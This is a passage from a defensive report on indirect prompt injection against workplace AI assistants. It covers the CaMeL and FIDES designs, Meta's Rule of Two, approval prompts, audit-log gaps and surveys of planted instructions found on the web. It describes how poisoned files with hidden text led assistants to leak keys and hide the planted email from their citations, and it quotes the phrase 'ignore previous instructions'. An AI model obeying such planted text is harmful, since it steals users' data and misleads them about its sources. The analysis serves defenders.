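Across the four settings, the ordinary assistant completed an average of about 84% of tasks without rules and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with the same rules, so hiding untrusted text recovered about a fifth of the loss. FIDES did better with a more capable model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

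Many of the failures happened because the rules worked as intended. Several banking tasks required the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file blocked it from scheduling a payment or updating the user's details. Other failures were the model's mistakes, such as confusing variable names.

AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with rules, but the researchers removed them after checking them by hand. Across the designs, they excluded attempts that the rules had blocked, actions that the rules permitted, and attacks that only altered text. The zeros are therefore best read as meaning that no attack broke the rules. Rewording alone shouldn't get an attack past the rules, because they don't depend on its wording.

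Published completion rates for CaMeL vary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports 67% on AgentDojo, but its citation for that figure leads to a different paper. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on only the banking tasks, with two newer models. CaMeL completed 37.5% of the tasks with its rules on, and between 66.7% and 70.8% with them off. With only 16 tasks, each run three times, the 37.5% has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points.

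With CaMeL's rules on, no attacks succeeded in 588 runs. With them off, 5 succeeded in 622 runs, so on these tasks, keeping the planning model away from untrusted text was enough to stop nearly every attack. The rules were still necessary for attacks like the one on Bob's address, where the plan is correct but a value in it is false.

*The LLMbda Calculus* presents a competing system, Randori. Using GPT-5.2 and with its rules on, Randori completed 75% of the same tasks, partly because its planning model can choose to treat certain untrusted data as trusted. The model makes this choice before any outside text can influence it, but too many such exceptions would let an injection through.

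Tallam and Miller, who work at the security firm SentinelAI, point out that using two models also slows the assistant down because it requires more requests. They estimate that having the quarantined model check ten emails could take more than ten seconds. A large company would also have to write and maintain a rule for every tool, possibly hundreds in total.

### What the labels don't catch

Both designs rely on the user's request and the tools being trustworthy. If an attacker gets the user to paste in a malicious request, the privileged model treats it as genuine. SearchLeak and CoSnitch began similarly, with a request inside a link.

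FIDES controls direct flows of data, but someone who can see which tools the assistant uses, and in what order, can still infer a little about the data behind those choices. Tallam and Miller describe a similar problem in CaMeL, in which a program requests a web page as many times as the value of a secret number. The page's owner learns the number by counting the requests, although no request contains it.

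The LLMbda paper also reports a gap in how CaMeL recovers from errors. When a program fails, the privileged model writes a new one after seeing an error message, which untrusted data may have influenced. CaMeL censors these messages to reduce the risk, but it does so outside the interpreter that checks the tags.

A false summary can also do harm without breaking any rule. Tallam and Miller give the example of a PDF with a line asking the reader to forward the file to an outside finance address. If the assistant repeats that line in its summary, an employee may forward the file.

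### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can apply a simpler version of the same idea without labeling every value. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties that an assistant may have:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Under Meta's rule, an assistant should do at most two of these three things in one session: process untrusted content, access private data or sensitive systems, and change data or communicate externally. A session ends when the assistant starts again with an empty context. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta and widened the last item to include changes, such as deleting a file.

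An assistant that searches a shared drive usually reads untrusted content (A) and has access to private data (B) already, so the rule restricts its ability to take actions or send data out (C). Meta's example is a travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details. It must ask the user before booking or paying, and it may open only addresses that trusted sources returned, not ones it composed itself. The limit on addresses resembles OpenAI's index rule and would have stopped ChatGPT from opening an address ending in Nadia's key.

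The assistant may also change modes during a session. For example, it could research a supplier on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens the company's contracts. The restriction must last for the rest of the session, because the web pages remain in the context and may contain malicious instructions.

The rule is easy to check, but it applies to the session as a whole. One file from a stranger gives the assistant property A even if the file has nothing to do with the next action, whereas FIDES could keep that file in an unopened variable. Starting with an empty context may not remove an attacker's influence if the assistant has long-term memory, as ZombieAgent showed. Meta says the rule supplements other security measures and acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

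### Should the assistant ask the user?

Users often have information that can't be derived from any rule. For example, the labels are the same whether Nadia's key is going to a thief or her bank details are going to a real supplier, but Nadia can tell the difference.

A user may stop checking approval requests if the assistant sends too many. Simon Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack in 2025 while jet-lagged. If an expert can make that mistake, so can an office worker handling the fifteenth approval of the day.

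Kolluri and colleagues argue that labels should therefore replace most requests for approval. Many assistants that can act for a user ask before every consequential action. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, reads files by itself in one popular code editor but needs approval to use other tools. In tests on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an assistant that always asked needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. Adding labels, so that it asked only when an action broke a rule, reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19.

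FIDES also looks less restrictive when compared with the assistant that always asks for approval. If nobody is available to approve anything, that assistant completes 24.3% of tasks, while FIDES completes 50.1%. Prudentia, a new version of FIDES whose planning model is given the rules and tries to avoid breaking them, completes 59.1%.

These experiments assumed that a person would notice and refuse every malicious action, so they measure how often the assistant asks for approval but don't measure how well people respond.

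Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once and the assistant does all ten, so one mistaken approval can affect every job. If Nadia approved the supplier agreement, the assistant would also treat its hidden white text as trusted, even though she can't see it.

The information in the question therefore matters. Nadia would learn almost nothing from "Load this image?", but she could make a sensible decision if the assistant told her that, after reading the supplier agreement, it was about to send shop-demo-4471, from "Website setup", to an unfamiliar server. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing people the labels and origins of data, since an attacker can't alter those, but they leave the design to future work.

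Tallam and Miller propose stricter checks for riskier actions. The assistant would read a calendar without asking, ask for a quick confirmation before moving a file to a shared folder, and require stronger approval before sending an email or money. Actions need to be sorted carefully, because one that seems minor can still leak data, as the calendar event did in Miggo's attack on Gemini.

### What the three vendors have deployed

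As of October 2026, there was no public evidence that ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot or Gemini used CaMeL or FIDES to control how they handle files. Microsoft had published a FIDES tutorial with code, and researchers were still extending CaMeL and testing it on simulated tasks that autumn.

The vendors use some fixed rules based on similar principles. Google limits which tools Gemini may use in sequence and requires confirmation for some actions. OpenAI restricts the addresses ChatGPT can open, and its optional Lockdown Mode removes most outside communication. This mode roughly matches Meta's advice for an assistant that reads both private data and strangers' text. For Copilot, Reddy and Gujral mention reported options to restrict outside communication. None of these measures tracks every value from its source to its destination.

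OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) warns that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent may take. It tells security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted limits.

### What an organization can do now

A company can't install CaMeL inside another company's assistant, but it can control much of what the assistant reads and where it can send data. The settings differ between products and subscriptions.

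| Measure | Step it interrupts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off connectors and sources nobody needs | Retrieval of the poisoned file; search for secrets | Sources that stay on; uploaded files |
| Limit which sites and folders the assistant searches | Search for secrets | Secrets in the remaining folders |
| Restrict files shared by outsiders | Delivery | Emails, invitations, downloads and colleagues' files |
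| Exclude files and emails labeled confidential | Search for secrets | Anything without the label |
| Turn off live browsing and outside images | Exfiltration | Apps that can write where an attacker can read |
| Move keys out of documents | Search for secrets | Salaries, contracts and other private text |
| Keep logs | None while the attack is running | The theft itself, though the company may discover it sooner |

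Administrators can turn off Gemini's connected sources one by one and choose which apps work in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. A sales team, for example, may need its shared drive but have little use for searching old chats. When a source is off, an attacker can't use it to give the assistant instructions or take data.

If everyone can open a folder, an attacker can reach it by deceiving any employee's assistant. Omar works in accounts and may need the page about adding suppliers, but he probably doesn't need the payment system's password on the same page. Moving the password to a more restricted page that Omar can't open protects it even if his assistant obeys the stranger's email. Excluding a site from the assistant's search protects it less if employees can still open its files and upload them to the assistant.

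**External sharing.** A rule that stops employees from sharing company files with outsiders does not necessarily stop outsiders from sharing files with employees. In GeminiJack, an outsider shared the poisoned document with an employee. If a company can't block incoming files, it can keep them in a folder the assistant doesn't search until someone has checked them. That check has to include hidden text.

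**Logs.** The most useful log would record the user's request, every file and email the assistant retrieved, every search it ran, and every outside address it contacted. The company's own network records may not be enough. They would have missed ShadowLeak, for example. The assistant's answer isn't a reliable record either, because Aim's email made Copilot omit that email from its citations. The retrieval software doesn't follow instructions in the text it handles, so a log it wrote would still list the email. Investigators could then find the poisoned item, remove it, and see which other users' assistants had read it.

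### When Copilot ignored confidentiality labels

A sensitivity label is a mark, such as "Confidential", that an employee or an automatic rule puts on a file or email. Data loss prevention policies can then keep Copilot from using labeled items. The labels protect the data an attacker wants to steal, but they don't identify the poisoned file, because a stranger's file won't be marked "Confidential".

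In early 2026, the labels failed to stop Copilot Chat from summarizing confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, although companies had set policies to prevent this. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that the fault was first noticed on January 21 and that Microsoft tracked it as CW1226324. The fault involved no attacker or hidden text, and Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes it to a code error.

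The inbox seems to have been unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that Copilot could presumably read entire conversations through the other two folders. A sent reply often includes the message it answers, so Copilot could read a confidential email in Sent Items even if it couldn't read the original in the inbox.

Microsoft began deploying a fix in early February, according to Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised*. In a statement included in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot had not excluded protected content as designed, and said it had updated the configuration for business customers worldwide. It also said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't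 already authorized to see".

That assurance does little to address the risk from poisoned files, which attackers use to steal data the victim is authorized to see. If an injection had reached Copilot during those weeks, Copilot's context could also have contained a confidential draft. None of these reports describes such an attack.

Microsoft also said that its access controls and data protection policies remained intact. That may be true of the policies as the companies wrote them, but Copilot didn't apply them in two folders. A label protects a message only if every part of the product that reads messages checks for it.

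Companies can test for this kind of fault by planting invented facts, as they can for outsiders' files. Here the facts go in labeled messages and files, one in each folder that the assistant might search, because an assistant that handles labels correctly in the inbox may not do so in Sent Items. The test is worth repeating after updates. No software fix will protect a password that somebody typed into an ordinary document and forgot to label.

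### Taking keys out of documents

An attacker can't steal Nadia's payment key from her drive if she keeps it somewhere else. She could move it to a password manager or, if programs use the key, a secrets manager, which stores keys and gives them only to approved programs. She could then replace the key in "Website setup" with a note of where it is kept. She also shouldn't connect that manager to the assistant, or the assistant's search could find the key there.

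An employee can see what an attacker might get by asking the assistant to search their own account for passwords and API keys. Zenity used hidden text to request roughly the same search. The search can miss a key in a screenshot or in a file with an unhelpful name, so it's useful as a first check but doesn't prove that a drive contains no passwords or keys.

Moving or deleting a key doesn't invalidate copies of it, which may remain in older versions of the document, in emails, or in anything an attacker has already taken. Anyone with a copy can keep using the key until Nadia deactivates it. She should create a new key, give it to her website, check that payments still work, and then deactivate shop-demo-4471. She should also limit what the new key can do, because a key that can only look up orders is less useful to a thief than one that can issue refunds.

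## Has anyone been robbed this way, and how serious are the findings?

The researchers who discovered AgentFlayer, EchoLeak, GeminiJack and ZombieAgent demonstrated them in tests, and none of their published accounts names a real victim.

The evidence is clearest for EchoLeak. Aim Security says Copilot customers were very likely at risk, but that Microsoft has confirmed none were affected. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, rated exploitation of the flaw as "none" in an assessment included in a public copy of the CVE record, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025).

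CISA made that assessment on June 14, 2025, three days after the disclosure, so it reflects only what was known by then. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence because an attack would have passed through its servers. But Aim doesn't explain how Microsoft checked or how far back its records went.

Criminals would also have had to find the flaws on their own, because Aim, Noma and Radware reported their attacks privately and published them only after the vendors had fixed the flaws.

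### Claims that thefts had already happened

The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to summarize and label news about AI systems. It labels an event an "incident" if an AI system caused harm and a "hazard" if it plausibly could have. According to the monitor's summary in *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, "incidents of data theft had already occurred" when OpenAI fixed the flaw.

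Radware's technical report describes only demonstrations, so it doesn't support this. Its example of stolen text is "Zvika Doe", apparently based on researcher Zvika Babo's first name.

The claim may have come from Radware's publicity. In a press release, Radware (2026) quoted its vice president Pascal Geenens as saying that companies can't see what AI agents do in the cloud, a blind spot "that attackers are already exploiting". He gave no example. The release's legal notice lists Geenens's sentence as a "forward-looking statement", a category for opinions and predictions that may prove wrong. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* repeated the quotation. Four days after the release, KBI.Media's *Radware Reveals ZombieAgent Zero-Click Vulnerability Enabling Silent AI Agent Takeover* carried a version in which Geenens said only that attackers "can exploit" the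 blind spot.

The monitor also labels GeminiJack an incident. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) lists eleven news articles about the flaw, nine labelled "incident" and two "hazard". According to the explanations for the two hazard labels, the articles report no actual harm. One of the incident labels is based on the reasoning that harm "has occurred or was possible", which removes the difference between the two categories.

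The OECD's monitor also labeled AgentFlayer an incident. *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* explains that researchers had demonstrated the attack and someone could have used it maliciously. A count of "incidents" from this monitor would therefore include researchers' tests.

### What a theft would leave behind

The lack of reported victims is not very reassuring, because victims can't easily tell that someone has robbed them. Grace received a normal answer about budgets. Nadia might notice fraudulent activity on her payment account, but she would have trouble connecting it to an agreement she had uploaded weeks earlier, because the key could also have leaked from her website or a former employee's computer.

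How much a company's administrator could see depends on which computer contacted the attacker. When the victim's browser loads the image directly, as in AgentFlayer and GeminiJack, the company's network log may contain the full address, including the stolen text, but someone would still have to notice one image request among thousands. For EchoLeak, the log would show only a connection to Microsoft Teams. Radware points out that ZombieAgent's main version would leave nothing in the log.

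The vendor is in the best position to investigate. Its systems handle the retrieved file and the model's answer, and in EchoLeak and ZombieAgent they also contacted the attacker's server. If the vendor kept records of these steps, it could search them for signs of the attack. But a search based on the researchers' version might miss a thief's version that was worded differently, and customers can't repeat the search themselves.

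### Files missing from Copilot's audit log

Microsoft gives companies an audit log that should show which files Copilot has read for each employee, but the log was incomplete for at least a year. A researcher at the security company Pistachio discovered the fault on July 4, 2025, according to the company's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. When he asked Copilot to summarize a file, the log recorded that Copilot had opened it, unless he also asked Copilot not to include a link to the file.

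The researcher found the vulnerability by accident. While testing a Pistachio product that used the log, he noticed that entries were sometimes missing even without a special request. Bargury had described the problem at Black Hat in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*, but Microsoft didn't finish fixing it until August 2025.

The gap therefore existed throughout the months when EchoLeak worked. Aim's email told Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, which resembles the request that kept files out of the log. Pistachio tested files, not emails, so Aim's instruction may not have kept the email out of the log. Even so, an administrator who found no signs of EchoLeak in the audit log would have had only weak evidence that no attack had occurred. Microsoft may have had better internal records, in which case the gap wouldn't undermine its statement about customers.

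Since Microsoft fixed Copilot's audit records, they have included details of the SharePoint files that Copilot used to build an answer, according to *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Tony Redmond, 2025). These details could help a company find a poisoned file after an attack. An investigator has to look for a "CopilotInteraction" entry, though, because the log doesn't record Copilot's reading as the employee opening the file.

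Microsoft had another logging fault at about the same time. Knowles (2026) reports in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* that from at least August 29 to September 25, 2025, Copilot Studio failed to log some changes to how agents were shared, published and protected by a login. During those weeks, someone could have made an agent easier to attack without leaving the expected record.

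### Attacks found on public web pages

Researchers have also looked for hidden instructions that strangers have already published. Three surveys from 2026 searched the web.

| Survey | Material searched | Instructions found | Attempts to steal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus results from two internet search services | 15,387 on 11,722 pages | 13 |
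| Google | Monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion pages | No total published | "A small number" |
| Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks | The firm's own monitoring data | 12 cases described, no total published | 1 of the 12 |

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They added pages from Censys and Shodan, which catalog computers connected to the internet. Many of the 31,206 matches were harmless, such as those in tutorials about prompt injection, and the team's checks removed half of all the matches. About eight in a million of the Common Crawl pages contained real instructions to an AI.

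Only 13 of those instructions were meant to steal data. Nine asked for the AI's system instructions and four for other secrets. Far more were meant to disrupt AI systems (8,894) or to stop them from reusing personal or copyrighted material (4,093), though some instructions counted toward more than one purpose. The most common template told the AI to return random numbers.

The group also ran 5,200 trials with 13 models to test whether they would follow planted instructions. Smaller models given only plain text did so up to 8% of the time. When the models also received the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. A connector that reduces a document to plain text may be closer to the riskier condition, but the trials used web pages and asked only for summaries.

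Google also searched Common Crawl for telltale phrases, then used Gemini to classify each match by purpose and had people review the results. It found pranks, advertising and attempts to keep AI systems away, but little sign that attackers were using the data-theft techniques researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the starting number, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

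Unit 42 concludes, more alarmingly, that criminals are "actively" using the technique. Its best example is a scam advertisement for military glasses that contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The intent was clearly criminal, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an AI ad reviewer in real use. Across its data, the most common aim was to make an AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). The attempt to steal information was a line in the footer of a personal website.

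Forcepoint, another security firm, described ten live examples of prompt injection in April 2026. The attackers' aims included stealing API keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*.

These surveys show that people plant instructions for AI systems, and that few of those found on public pages try to steal data. They are much weaker evidence about connected drives. A poisoned agreement sent to Nadia would never appear in Common Crawl, and an attacker who wants private files has more reason to send one than to publish a web page. The phrase searches would also probably have missed Aim's email, which never mentioned AI. A count of what Google's and Microsoft's classifiers catch in emails and shared files would be far more relevant.

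### Why EchoLeak has two severity scores

News coverage of EchoLeak often included Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, gave the same flaw 7.5. Both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and GCVE lists their scoring choices.

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of private data | High | High |
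| Ability to alter data | Low | None |
| Harm extends beyond the faulty component | Yes | No |
| Action needed from the user | None | None |
| Ease of attack (subscore) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact (subscore) | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Overall score | 9.3, critical | 7.5, high |

The system adds the two subscores and, if the harm extends beyond the faulty component, multiplies the total by 1.08:

$$\text{Microsoft: }1.08\times(3.9+4.7)\approx 9.3\qquad \text{NVD: }3.9+3.6=7.5$$

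The two organizations agreed on how easy the attack was and how much private data it exposed. Microsoft presumably treated SharePoint and the mailbox as separate from Copilot, while NVD treated them as part of one product. Both choices are defensible. Treating all three as one product, with nothing else changed, would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2.

Microsoft and NVD also both decided that the attack needed no action from the user, although Omar had to ask Copilot a question. People disagree about whether that counts as "zero-click", but including his question would have lowered each score by about a point, to 8.2 for Microsoft and 6.5 for NVD.

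None of these numbers measures how often anyone used the attack. They estimate how much harm it could do and how easily.

### Why many flaws have no CVE number

CVE numbers originally helped customers work out which software to update. Customers have less need for that help when an assistant runs on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can fix a flaw for everyone at once. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that a 2019 rule allowed numbers for cloud flaws that required action by customers or others in the industry. EchoLeak would probably not have received a number under that practice.

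Microsoft announced a broader policy in June 2024, in *Toward greater transparency*. It would assign CVE numbers to critical cloud flaws even when customers didn't need to act, according to TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities* (2025). EchoLeak met that standard, but the audit log fault did not because Microsoft rated it "important", one level below critical. Microsoft first cited its old policy to Pistachio's researcher, saying it assigned numbers only when customers had to act. It mentioned the rating after he objected. Microsoft also said it had no plans to tell customers that their logs might be incomplete.

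The researcher accepts that this followed Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy. A hospital or bank may have to prove who opened a confidential file, so it needs to know about gaps in old logs even though it has no update to install.

Other vendors use their own categories. In April 2025, Google classified a flaw that could leak a user's name, location and past activities from Gemini's memory as an "Abuse Risk" and paid a bounty for it, according to Tenable (2025). Radware's detailed timeline for ZombieAgent includes no CVE number. Copilot may have more CVE entries only because Microsoft publishes more of its flaws, so a company that compared AI assistants by CVE count might wrongly conclude that Copilot was the most dangerous.

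### Who benefits from the warnings

Most of the companies that discovered these attacks, including Aim and Noma, sell protection against them. Radware's report on ZombieAgent ends with an invitation to try the company's protection for AI agents.

Commercial interest is a poor reason to doubt that the flaws existed. Microsoft had no commercial motive to exaggerate EchoLeak, yet it gave the flaw a higher score than NVD did. Google confirmed GeminiJack, and Bugcrowd confirmed ZombieAgent. Commercial interest is a better reason to be cautious about claims the vendors didn't confirm, such as Noma's suggestion that one document could expose years of email, or Geenens' remark about attackers. The vendors have a commercial interest too, because saying that no customers were affected protects their sales.

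These reports don't mention any real victims. That suggests the researchers hadn't found any, since a security company could use such a case to publicize its products. But the researchers were testing for flaws and probably couldn't see other customers' logs.
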